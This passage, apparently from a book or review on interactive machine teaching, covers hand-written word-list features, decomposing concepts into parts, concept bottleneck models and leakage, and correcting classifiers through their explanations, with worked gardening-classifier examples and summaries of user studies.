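The claim is sound for a teacher who writes a word list from general knowledge before seeing the training pages. The list can be useless, but it can't reflect coincidences in pages the teacher hasn't read. In error-driven featuring, the teacher compares the misclassified page with the others and looks for a difference. Any two pages differ in hundreds of ways, and some of those differences will seem meaningful to a teacher looking for an explanation, even if they are coincidences.

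Teachers can also pick up chance errors from the software's estimates. In an experiment on predicting star ratings from reviews of kitchen products, 45 students and researchers rated the relevance of 70 keywords on sliders from 0 to 1. For 23 participants, all the sliders started at 0. For the other 22, they started at the software's own estimates, which came from only 500 reviews. The second group's answers correlated more strongly with those estimates, averaging 0.46 against 0.33 for the first group.

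If the software treats these answers as independent advice, it counts the same 500 reviews twice. To correct for this, the researchers assumed that each answer combined the person's own knowledge with the number on the screen, and inferred what the person had added. Someone who sees 0.89 for "best" and answers 0.90 has added almost nothing, so the corrected figure is 0.53, close to an even chance. Someone who sees 0.20 for "heavy" and answers 0.36 evidently thinks the word matters, and the corrected figure is 0.69.

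The mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without advice, 1.744 with the second group's raw answers and 1.705 after the correction. The correction lowered the error for all 22 people. So their advice was useful even when the software's estimates had influenced it, and correcting for that influence made it more useful. The raw answers of the group that saw no estimates gave about the same error as the second group's, 1.749, so showing the estimates did no measurable harm overall.

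Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found a less favourable result with a different kind of feedback. They gave 25 people with some machine-learning training a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. It had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases. Each participant kept or deleted each of 56 of the most informative ones. For each, they saw the classifier's F1 scores with and without it, measured on 100 other reviews.

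The average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that nobody had used for decisions. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.23), but the improvement participants had seen on screen was clearly absent on the larger set. The two scores for a word typically differed by four or five points, and a few changed answers are enough to produce that difference with 100 reviews.

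The participants relied mainly on how positive or negative a word sounded, rather than on its score. In a companion experiment with made-up scores, 100 online workers decided in much the same way, though less consistently. In both groups, how the word sounded influenced decisions about three times as much as the score did. Training in machine learning evidently made little difference to people's general approach, which makes the result more relevant to people without that training.

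It is still only partial evidence against word lists, because participants could only delete single words from a classifier that had thousands of others, and couldn't add anything. Writing a list of words for bad acting might give the classifier information about films, which deleting "awful" does not.

Wu and colleagues also expected that taking the worst-classified document and editing features until the classifier got it right would be especially harmful. They tested this in 97,200 simulated runs across film reviews, tweets and spam emails. The simulated user who worked this way did no worse than those who edited features in other ways. None of the three strategies reliably improved the classifiers. The edits helped slightly with 500 labelled documents, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did slight harm with 5,000. The number of documents affected the final score much more than the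 edits did, so more labelling may have been a better use of time.

A teacher's knowledge protects against the meaningless words that software finds, but not against repeated choices based on the same few pages, so "immune" is too strong. The usual safeguard is to keep two sets of labelled pages out of training. The teacher checks new features on one and saves the other for a final test, because a set used to make fifty decisions no longer gives an unbiased score. Wu and colleagues note that some interactive tools don't separate the sets this way.

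### Feature bugs

A feature is too general if it matches pages the teacher did not have in mind. "Basket" was meant to find shops, but it also occurs in advice on hanging baskets. Such a bug usually shows up as errors on pages that have little in common except the feature. The teacher can find it earlier by reading a few words on either side of twenty occurrences in the sampling set. The teacher can then remove the word, replace it with a phrase such as "add to basket", or use a list that takes account of context.

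A feature can also be too narrow, fixing only the page the teacher is looking at. A teacher who fixes a page about orchids by adding the word "orchid" will see the same error on pages about ferns and cacti. Jandot and colleagues advise using a broader category, so if the classifier mislabels a page about the piano, the teacher should add musical instruments. This is in tension with the advice on general features, because each added word could cause another false match like "May". Word suggestions broaden a list without relying on the teacher's memory, but the teacher has to check each one. Testing on a few similar pages held back from training will show whether a fix works on more than one page.

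Some teachers write features for only one class. A person teaching "gardening" may build ten lists of gardening words and none for shops, visitor attractions or furniture. If every list counts in a page's favour, a furniture catalogue with more of these words than a pruning guide will always score higher. This bug shows up as a group of wrong pages at the very top of the classifier's ranking. The classifier needs evidence against a page, such as a count of shop words, so adding more gardening words won't help. Flock's pairs make this bug less likely because people describe what distinguishes two classes instead of what defines one.

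The hardest bug to see is a feature that stands in for something else. Suppose a teacher wants to exclude visitor attractions and writes a list with "tickets", "café" and "opening hours". The list works on the training pages, but it will also count against an allotment society that announces the opening hours of its seed store. If these words appear mainly on pages about visitor attractions in the sampling set, neither the training set nor a held-back set will reveal the problem. The teacher has to look deliberately for pages where the feature doesn't match its intended meaning, such as gardening advice that mentions tickets.

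A teacher's sense of what is meaningful can also lead them to reject a useful feature. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" is a sign of a positive review, probably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A teacher would be tempted to delete the word because it looks like an obvious mistake. If they read some of the reviews that contain it, they would see that the phrase "no problems" is a better feature.

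### When the model learns its own features

Most current text and image classifiers learn their features from data, so a person doesn't have to write them. For text, a neural network trained on large amounts of other text turns each page into a long list of numbers. This removes much of the work described above. If the training text covered orchids, the network will usually place the orchid page near other pages on plants, even if nobody has supplied a word list containing "misting".

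Using a neural network's numbers as features also removes the signal that error-driven featuring depends on. Suppose the network describes each page by 768 numbers and the teacher has labelled 300 pages. Even a linear classifier can almost always fit every label with that many numbers, so the teacher rarely sees a training error that would prompt a new feature. The limits still hold, but an invalidation set could contain up to 770 pages, and nobody could say what the numbers describing them mean.

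Feature blindness still occurs, as *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) showed for pictures. But Veikherman and colleagues (2026) found that models often contain the evidence for the right answer, so a missing feature is now a less likely explanation for any single error. A teacher who adds a word list in such a case may only repeat information that the model has but doesn't use.

Teachers can still express what they know as readable features if software translates them. *LIMEADE* (2020) presents a method for models whose own features mean nothing to the user. It explains a prediction with a weighted list of readable features, which typically differ from the model's own, and lets the user respond in the same terms. The software then creates artificial labeled examples that represent the features the user chose, and retrains the model with them. If the feature is "basket" and the teacher has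 forgotten about hanging baskets, the model learns this error too, and the teacher can no longer look for it in a word list.

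## Breaking a concept into simpler concepts

Some distinctions are too complicated for a word list. The gardening teacher's list of visitor words also counts against an allotment society's page announcing the opening hours of its seed store. The teacher can recognise a visitor attraction on sight, so they can label pages to train a separate classifier for that concept. The gardening classifier then uses the new classifier's output as one of its features. Simard and colleagues call this decomposition.

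### Parts, plain features and schemas

In the 2017 terminology, a feature is any concept that gives each page a number, so a part becomes a feature as soon as another classifier uses it. The teacher makes a plain feature, such as a word list, by writing down what the software should count. A part instead has its own examples, labels and features, and may have its own parts, so the teacher can build it without being able to explain how they recognise it.

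One edit to the schema can relabel all the grouped botanical-garden pages, but the software needs a taught classifier to recognise new pages about botanical gardens. The gardening classifier can then give that classifier's output a negative weight and the output of a bonsai classifier a positive one. The sampling set has to contain enough botanical-garden and bonsai pages to teach both classifiers.

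### "A or B but not both"

Sometimes the teacher has to break a concept into parts because the learner can't represent it with the features it has. The usual example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which means A or B but not both. Suppose the teacher wants to find specialist growing guides. Feature A is 1 if a page covers flowers and 0 if it doesn't, and feature B does the same for vegetables. Pages that cover only one of them are specialist guides, while pages that cover both are general seed catalogues, which the teacher doesn't want.

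A linear classifier with weights u and v and a constant b would have to satisfy

b < 0,  u + b > 0,  v + b > 0,  u + v + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, so u + v + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so u + v + b is also positive and the last condition fails. One page of each kind therefore makes an invalidation set of four pages, the largest possible with two features.

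Simard and colleagues fix this by adding a third feature, C, which means "A and B". A linear classifier can learn C from A and B, for example with the score A + B − 1.5, which is above zero only when both are 1. C is 1 when that score is positive and 0 otherwise. A second linear classifier then uses the score A + B − 2C − 0.5, which is above zero only when exactly one of A and B is 1.

| Flowers (A) | Vegetables (B) | A + B − 1.5 | C | A + B − 2C − 0.5 | Specialist guide? |
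|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

The first classifier has to pass on its yes-or-no answer, not its raw score. If C were A + B − 1.5, the second score would be another weighted sum of A and B, and no such sum classifies every page correctly. A mistake in C also affects the final score. If C is wrongly 0 for a page about dahlias and pumpkins, the final score is 1.5, so the classifier accepts this catalogue and gives it a higher score than a real specialist guide.

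A decision tree or a neural network can learn XOR from A and B alone, so with these learners the main reason to break a concept into simpler ones is to help the teacher.

### Does it make teaching manageable?

Simard and colleagues argue by analogy with programming. The engineers who were sure they could write Tetris could not have examined every arrangement of pieces on the screen, but they could divide the program into modules, such as input, scoring and display, that were each small enough to write and test.

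Breaking a concept into simpler ones can greatly reduce the number of cases a teacher has to decide. Suppose the right answer depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a page, which have 1,024 combinations. If it depends on two simpler questions, each about a different five of the facts, the teacher has to decide 32 combinations for each question and four for combining the answers, or 68 in all. But of the 2^1,024 possible rules for ten facts, at most 2^68 can be broken down this way for any given split into two groups of five. The teacher therefore needs a concept that happens to have simple parts, and has to find them.

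Simard and colleagues think teachers can sometimes infer how the program in their own heads works, even though they can't look it up the way a programmer can look up the exact rules of Tetris. They compare this to Socrates's method of asking questions whose answers made the main question easier. Decomposing concepts is a learned skill, they say, and some teachers have more of it than others. They estimate that a smart student who had spent two weeks learning a programming language wouldn't know where to start programming Tetris, and that most people would need 6 to 12 months of practice. If learning to decompose concepts takes a similar amount of time, that is hard to reconcile with the promise that a gardener can teach a classifier without special training.

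A teacher may find several decompositions and have no obvious reason to prefer one. For example, specialist guides can also be defined as the pages that are "flowers only" (A − B − 0.5) or "vegetables only" (B − A − 0.5). This version gives the same four answers. It needs an extra classifier, but its parts may be easier to label. Switching from one decomposition to another, which programmers call refactoring, can require the teacher to label pages for the new parts.

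Another difference from Tetris is that a program module can be exactly right, while a taught classifier seldom is. If five parts are each right on 95% of pages and their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.95^5, or 77%, of pages. If the errors always fall on the same pages, the figure is 95%, and if no two fall on the same page, it is 75%. The whole classifier can be right more often than this, because an error in one part doesn't always change the final answer.

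*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence both for dividing up a task and for the way errors accumulate. In the study, classifiers checked whether completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits were valid, meaning that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contained every digit from 1 to 9. One classifier judged these 27 conditions separately and combined the answers, while an ordinary neural network learned to judge the whole board. Both could pass boards to a person, but the target was 99% accuracy on the boards they kept. With a dataset of 1,000 boards, the classifier that judged the conditions separately could keep 80% of them, and the ordinary network only 3%.

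The researchers then lowered the resolution so that the handwriting was hard to read. Accuracy on each condition fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong condition rose from a quarter to more than half. Independent errors would produce a similar rise, from 24% of boards at an error rate of 1% per condition to 56% at a rate of 3%. The classifier with parts could now keep only 59% of the boards, but the ordinary network could still keep only 4%.

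Sudoku is easier to break into simpler concepts than "gardening" because its rules specify the parts, and gardening has no such rules. Skirzyński and colleagues expect results similar to those for Sudoku when checking forms, where every required section must be complete.

### What people do when asked to explain a concept

*Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching* (Ng, Suh and Ramos, 2020) uses "knowledge decomposition" more broadly, to mean identifying and expressing any knowledge that might help a learner. The study examined what kinds of knowledge people teach a text classifier, how they think of it and where they have difficulty. *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (Ramos, Ng and colleagues, 2019) reported partial results from what appears to be the same study.

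Twenty people each spent 45 minutes teaching an imaginary system to label documents "business", "food" or both. Researchers played the system, asking questions and telling participants what it did and didn't understand. Participants wrote useful knowledge on sticky notes and arranged the notes into a map. The researchers' questions made them break their ideas down further. For example, someone who had mentioned a "header" then explained it by font size and the order of the content.

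The researchers told participants not to worry about how the system learned, but participants formed mental models of it anyway. Ramos and colleagues inferred five of these mental models from this study and a second one with pictures. Participants treated the learner and the classifier it produces as a single thing. They expected it to follow rules, such as calling a document "food" if certain words occur often enough. They wanted to mark some evidence as stronger. They used examples to steer the system and often looked through the documents before labelling any.

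The fifth model, that knowledge belongs to only one label, is the most likely to cause trouble. Some participants rejected "money" as a concept because it applies to both business and food, and many of their maps had regions that did not overlap. But a restaurant chain's earnings report and a recipe both contain food words, and the money concept distinguishes them. Ramos and colleagues concluded in a poster about the work that teachers withheld useful knowledge because of how they thought the learner worked. That is plausible, but researchers played the system, so there was no classifier on which to measure the loss.

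*A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* (Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2020) reports the study with pictures in full. Twelve employees of a large technology company, six of whom had never built a machine-learning model, explained concepts such as "person riding bicycle" to an imaginary learner called Pixie. They usually began with the typical case and added exceptions when they saw pictures that didn't fit. They described objects, their attributes and the relations between them, using many qualifiers such as "often" and "mostly". Eight said they adjusted their explanations to what they thought Pixie knew.

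Participants struggled to explain abstract ideas such as "natural" as opposed to "man-made", shapeless things such as the ground, and textures such as water, so they showed examples instead. They also found it easier to explain why one picture qualified than to state a rule that would hold for every picture.

The researchers then built a working version of Pixie, and eight people spent 40 minutes teaching it to find people riding bicycles. On average, each person entered six descriptions, such as "person on top of bicycle". Three said the task was surprisingly challenging. They had to choose between "person on top of bicycle" and "person holding handlebars", and one of them realised only later that people also hold the handlebars of bicycles they aren't riding. Another counted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle but not the same scooter without one, and said they couldn't explain why.

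These sessions provide no evidence that the descriptions improved the classifier, because Pixie's recognisers learned only from the boxes that people drew on pictures. The participants didn't know this, and teachers who can't tell which of their actions changed a classifier will misjudge what caused its errors. One participant felt during teaching that Pixie had come to share their idea of the concept. When it did badly on the test pictures, they blamed much of this on their own muddled descriptions, which had not affected its predictions.

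### Correcting a part instead of the answer

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions by first estimating simpler concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g takes the input x and estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, and f predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For a knee x-ray, g estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f uses these estimates to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can correct that value and get a new grade.

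On the x-rays, the bottleneck model's typical error was slightly smaller than an ordinary network's, and correcting two concepts reduced it from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong on 19.9% of pictures and the ordinary network on 17.5%, but corrections improved the bottleneck models considerably. The corrections came from the answers recorded in the datasets, so no radiologist or birdwatcher took part in the tests. For the birds, Koh and colleagues also used majority votes to give every bird of a species in the training data the same attributes, which they say makes the results optimistic.

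They also found that a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. However, each x-ray needs ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck model still takes 2.75 times as many judgements in total. The extra labelling is worthwhile when x-rays are scarce or a doctor is already looking at them. It would be a poor choice for the gardener, who has plenty of unlabelled pages and little time.

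Changing a concept's value corrects one prediction but doesn't change the model. To prevent the same mistake on the next x-ray, someone has to add the corrected example to the first stage's training set and retrain.

People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of two types of fictional robots, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. They simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. The model's accuracy rose from 84.5% without help to 88.6% when the expert could correct one uncertain concept per robot, but fell to 86.6% when the expert could correct three and to 86.0% with no limit. Such an expert would get all seven concepts right for only 21% of robots if the errors were independent. A tool should therefore ask only about the concept that matters most, unless the person is very reliable.

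### Leakage

Correcting a concept can also make a good prediction worse. The first stage usually passes on a probability, which can contain more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose another teacher counts botanical gardens as gardening but excludes stadium tours, and the only part is "visitor attraction". The first stage gives botanical gardens a probability of 0.7 and stadiums 0.9. The second stage can separate them with the score 8 − 10p, where p is that probability. The score is 1 for the gardens and −1 for the stadiums. The teacher then notices that a botanical garden is certainly a visitor attraction and changes its value to 1. The correction is true, but the score falls to −2 and the classifier rejects the page.

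Researchers call this leakage. It can arise when software trains both stages together, because the first stage can then use the concept values to convey whatever helps the second. Koh and colleagues trained such models to minimise

(error in the answers) + λ × (error in the concepts).

With λ set to 0.01 for the x-rays, the predicted concepts matched their names so poorly that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

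Passing on only yes or no, as in the XOR example, limits leakage. But according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models built this way start out much less accurate and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts, although they do well once most are corrected.

Adjusting newer models' estimates still sometimes makes correct predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adjusting a model's estimates with recorded concept labels raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74% to 87.06%. This corrected 41% of the errors but made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong. On the bird photographs, it corrected 61% of the errors but made 9.9% of the correct predictions wrong. Shuffling the concept labels removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on what the concepts meant.

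In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the first stage outputs a caption, which a person can edit like any other text. On pictures from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The researchers took that concept from the correct class, so the result shows that the classifier uses the caption but doesn't show that someone who doesn't know the answer could correct the caption.

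### Parts from a language model

Because labelling every part is expensive, developers increasingly use language models to propose the concepts, judge whether each one applies to an example, or correct another model's judgements. Skirzyński and colleagues use the term "typed decision models" for systems in which a developer writes fixed questions, a language model answers them and a rule turns the answers into a decision. They count these systems as concept bottleneck models in which the questions are the concepts.

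Their robot experiments give reasons for caution about all three uses. When a language model chose the concepts, the standard bottleneck model classified 72.7% of the robots correctly. Replacing its concept estimates with the true values lowered this to 64.1%, and letting a language model make the corrections lowered it to 41.1%, which is worse than chance.

To find out why true values lowered accuracy, the researchers rounded each of the model's concept estimates to yes or no. Rounding didn't change the model's judgement about any concept, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the second stage must have been using information in the exact probabilities. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. But when people had chosen and labelled the concepts, true values helped more than the model's rounded estimates did.

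A language model can also make poor corrections even when its average accuracy is good. On the concepts from people, it was right about 80% of the time, as was the simulated expert. But the expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's corrections gave it only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A teacher who wants a language model to judge the simpler concepts should therefore check its accuracy on each one.

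### Decomposition bugs

When a classifier with parts gets a page wrong, the teacher can find the source of the error by correcting the parts one at a time. For the page about dahlias and pumpkins, setting C to 1 changes the final score from 1.5 to −0.5, which is right, so the bug is in the "A and B" classifier and the page belongs in that classifier's training set. If the answer is still wrong when every part is right, the problem is the choice of parts or how the classifier combines them. Leakage can make this test unreliable, so the tool should first check that rounding each part's answer to yes or no leaves most predictions unchanged.

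When the list of simpler concepts is missing one the classifier needs, errors remain however carefully the teacher corrects the others. In one experiment, a robot's feet could have any of ten shapes, each either pointed or flat. The training pictures contained only six of those shapes, and the concept list named those six instead of "pointed" and "flat". For a robot with a new shape, all six concepts were false. Even with every concept corrected, the standard model was right on 77% of such robots, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointed" on the list, it was right on 91% of the robots with new shapes and 93% of the others. The remedy is a broader category, as it is when a word list has "orchid" but the teacher needs "house plants".

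A toolmaker could instead let the second stage use the original page as well as the parts. Koh and colleagues warn that a person can then no longer rely on correcting one part, because the same information may also reach the answer directly from the page. Three designs that were more elaborate and let extra information through did not beat an ordinary network on the robots either, even with perfect corrections.

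A teacher can also create a gap by deleting a part that seems useless. The robot model could detect knees no better than chance. When the researchers set the weight for knees to zero, accuracy without corrections improved. But correcting all the concepts then added only one or two points instead of about eight, because the model could no longer use a person's correction about knees, which was the most useful one.

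**Parts that wrongly exclude each other.** The participants who drew maps without overlaps would probably have declared parts mutually exclusive when they weren't. Suppose the gardener declares flowers and vegetables mutually exclusive, but 30 of 300 pages labelled "flowers" also cover vegetables. If the tool uses every flower page as a negative example for vegetables, it adds 30 mislabeling errors. The teacher can check for this bug by reading the pages that score high on both parts. If some of them belong to both, the teacher should remove the exclusion from the schema before adding any features.

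Some parts of a concept are easy to name but hard to label consistently. A teacher judging whether a page is "natural" or "aesthetically pleasing" may label the same page differently a week later. To test a proposed part, the teacher can label the same fifty pages for it twice and compare their consistency with their consistency on the target concept. If they are less consistent on the part, they may do better to label the target directly, as Pixie's teachers did when they gave up explaining and pointed to examples. Dividing the part further helps only if the smaller parts are easier to label consistently.

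Parts of a classifier that look separate may depend on each other. Two classifiers may share a word list, so that one bad word produces errors in both on the same pages, and the teacher can't take their agreement as confirmation. Parts can also become dependent through training. If the second stage has learned from a botanical-garden classifier that misses arboretums, it may have found another way to reject them, and repairing the botanical-garden classifier can then make the second stage less accurate. The x-ray models behaved somewhat like this. Those whose second stage had learned from the first stage's imperfect estimates did better without corrections, while the one that had learned from true concept values did better once all ten concepts were corrected.

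Simard and colleagues propose a remedy taken from programming, in which the teacher groups related classifiers into a "solution" and the software trains them together. A classifier borrowed from a different solution stays at a fixed version until the teacher chooses to update it. The teacher can run the whole classifier on the same test pages before and after each update, and go back to the old version if the old one did better.

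## Correcting a classifier through its explanations

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can correct the steps behind a single prediction. Most classifiers have no named steps, but software can show which parts of a page a prediction depended on. If those reasons are wrong, the person can correct them, and the classifier can learn from the corrections as well as the labels. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways of doing this to teach new classifiers and repair existing ones.

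### Editing the weight of a word

Suppose the gardening classifier uses every word as a separate feature. Most of the gardening pages in the training set come from one magazine, which ends each article with an invitation to subscribe, so the learner gives "subscribe" a large weight. When the classifier wrongly accepts a page from a football magazine, the software shows the teacher how much each word added to the score.

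| | Weight | Football magazine | Tulip article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subscribe" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "tulip" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "season" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "goal" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Constant | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score | | 1 | 4 |
| Score without "subscribe" | | −2 | 1 |

The teacher marks "subscribe" as irrelevant, and the software retrains the classifier with that word's weight fixed at zero. Even if the other weights stay the same, the classifier now rejects the football page and still accepts the tulip article.

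Correcting only the label might not have worked. The learner could fit the new label by changing the weight of "goal" from −2 to −4, which would lower the football page's score to −1. The weight of "subscribe" would stay the same, so a rugby magazine's page that contains "subscribe" and none of the other words would still score 2.

Explanations add to the methods described so far by revealing faults behind correct labels. The classifier labels the tulip article correctly, so a teacher who looks only at errors has no reason to open it, but the explanation for that label shows the same fault.

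### What people want to change

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people without a computing background could give this kind of advice. Thirteen students read printed emails that software had sorted into an Enron employee's four folders. Each printout explained the choice with a rule, lists of words for and against the folder, or a similar email already in that folder. The students could write anything they liked on the printouts.

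Participants made 331 comments and suggestions. About 53% concerned which words the classifier should use, and 12% concerned how much a word should count. Other suggestions involved things that a word-weight classifier can't represent, such as filing a reply with the message it answers. The researchers estimated that existing learning algorithms could incorporate about half of the suggestions without major changes.

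The students found rules easiest to understand. When the explanation was a similar email, only four of the 13 could predict where the classifier would put a new message. The lists of words that counted against a folder also confused people, and nobody said anything good about them. This matters for the gardening teacher because the classifier often needs evidence against a page, which seems to be the hardest part of an explanation to read.

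The students disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the emails. Judging by how the mailbox's owner had filed them, the students were right on 22% and wrong on 6%, so about one in five of their disagreements was mistaken.

The same group later tested whether the advice would have made a classifier more accurate. They used 50 training emails, 11 emails that the students had commented on and 371 test emails, all from two of the folders. One method turned the advice into constraints by deleting words that students had rejected and requiring words they had stressed to count strongly towards the right folder. Compared with using only the students' corrected folders, this lowered accuracy by about 5% for advice on word lists and 3% for advice on similar emails.

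The researchers found several reasons why the students' words did not always improve the classifier. Students often named words the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news. The words they named sometimes made up too small a share of the features to change a decision. Some constraints also forced the learner into worse settings for other words.

Another method used the students' words as a second classifier, which helped the first choose unlabelled emails to add to the training set. The method improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 students when they gave advice on word lists, a statistically significant gain. It brought no clear gain with advice on similar emails. The same advice could help or harm depending on how the software used it, and the person giving it can't see that from the screen.

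### EluciDebug

Kulesza and several members of this group developed the idea into "explanatory debugging", in which the software shows the reasons for each prediction and the user corrects them in the same display. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, which looks like an email program. It shows the words behind a prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence. A separate panel shows each word the classifier uses with two bars, one for each folder. Users can drag a bar up or down, add or remove words, and undo any change.

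The classifier is naive Bayes, which estimates how probable each word is in each class and combines these estimates with the sizes of the classes. For one word and one class, the estimate is

(p + F) / (Σp + ΣF),

where F is the number of times the word occurs in that class's training messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. When a user drags a bar up, the software increases p.

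Suppose a gardening classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in all in the gardening pages, and "bulb" occurs once. With one imaginary occurrence added for each word, the probability of "bulb" is (1 + 1)/(10 + 40), or 4%. If the teacher drags the bar for "bulb" up so that p, its number of imaginary occurrences, becomes 7, the probability rises to (7 + 1)/(16 + 40), or 14%. If the teacher then labels similar pages until there are ten times as many, the real counts rise to 10 and 400 and the probability falls to 17/416, or 4%, which almost erases the effect of the teacher's advice. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the real ones, which keeps the probability at (70 + 10)/(160 + 400), or 14%.

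The researchers tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each person had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from those about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label another 1,185. Forty people used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages.

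| | Explanations and editing | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word from the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program also added about 34 words on average and removed eight, including most of the ten the software had chosen. Each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as a label did in the other group.

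The third row of the table is less favourable. During the session, the labels-only group's classifier could use just ten words at a time, a limit that EluciDebug imposed to keep its explanations short. When the researchers later removed the limit, people who had only labelled messages had the better classifiers. Ordinary text classifiers have no such limit, so for a task like this one, half an hour of labelling would have been the better use of time. But people can tell hockey from baseball quickly, and there were plenty of messages about both. After equal numbers of actions, the group with explanations did at least as well with or without the limit, so editing should be more useful when suitable pages are scarce or slow to read.

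Being able to edit may also have discouraged people from labelling. Three people with the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. A tool that offers both editing and labelling should remind users that labels still help.

### Did people understand the classifier better?

In the test of understanding, participants saw three training messages on new topics and explained why a classifier would sort 12 other messages as it did. People who had used the explanations scored 52% higher than those who had not. Most of the difference came from words that had no obvious link to a topic but happened to occur in its training messages. On these words, people who had used the explanations scored 6.8 out of 8, and the other participants scored 2.8.

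A teacher needs to notice words like "subscribe". During the test, the explanation group had a sheet that, like EluciDebug's panel, showed the important words, so part of their advantage may have come from reading the answers off it. Neither group understood that the classifier also favours the larger class. The explanation group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this, although EluciDebug had shown the folder sizes beside every prediction.

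Across all 77 people, those who understood more tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The correlation also combines the two groups, which differed in both understanding and accuracy, so it can't show that understanding itself improved the classifiers.

An earlier experiment gives more reason to doubt that fuller explanations help people correct a classifier. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) tested AutoCoder, which helps researchers sort pieces of an interview transcript into categories. Seventy-four people without machine-learning experience each used two of its four versions. Every version showed reasons for its predictions and accepted corrections. One added details of the classifier's logic, such as words whose absence had mattered. Another added information about the classifier's output, such as its confidence in each prediction.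 A third added both, and the fourth added neither.

The researchers compared each classifier with one that had learned from the same person's labels but not from their other corrections. Only the version that added information about output produced a significant improvement. F1 rose by 18% on average, but changes ranged from a fall of 33% to a rise of 204%. In the other versions, many corrections made the classifier worse. People found the version with extra logic the most frustrating and demanding.

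A teacher therefore needs to see both the classifier's reasons and the effect of correcting them. After each edit, the software can list the pages whose predictions changed, and the teacher can read a few and undo the edit if it made the predictions worse.

### Neural networks: penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has no single weight for "subscribe" that a teacher could set to zero, because the effect of each word depends on the others. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start instead from the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input, such as a pixel or a word count, changed slightly. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter for a given example, and training then minimises

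(error on the labels) + λ × Σ (gradient at each marked input)² + (a penalty on large weights).

In full, the middle term is

λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²,

where A_nd is 1 if someone has marked input d of example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k.

With two classes and a logistic classifier, the gradient for a word with weight w is w(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that the page is about gardening. The tulip article scores 4, so p is 0.98, and the gradient for "subscribe" is 3 × (1 − 1.96), or about −2.9. Its square is 8.4. If the weight falls from 3 to 1, the square falls to 0.6, while the error on the label rises by only 0.1. Training therefore moves the weight towards zero, as long as the other words are enough to predict the label.

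In a network, the gradient differs from page to page, so a teacher can mark a word as irrelevant on just one page. For example, a teacher could mark "season" as irrelevant on a football page without preventing the network from using it on a page about sowing.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. It reached 96% when the pictures had no squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored its accuracy to that level.

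This shows that the penalty works when the marks are correct. The researchers knew exactly what to mark because they had added the squares themselves, whereas a teacher first has to notice the misleading cue. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the marks as feedback from a user, but no user gave feedback in the digit experiment.

Marking pictures can also take many hours. In another test, with small coloured pictures, two rules fitted all the labels, and the researchers used marks to push the network from one rule to the other. They needed to mark around 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked pictures were enough if every training batch included some of them.

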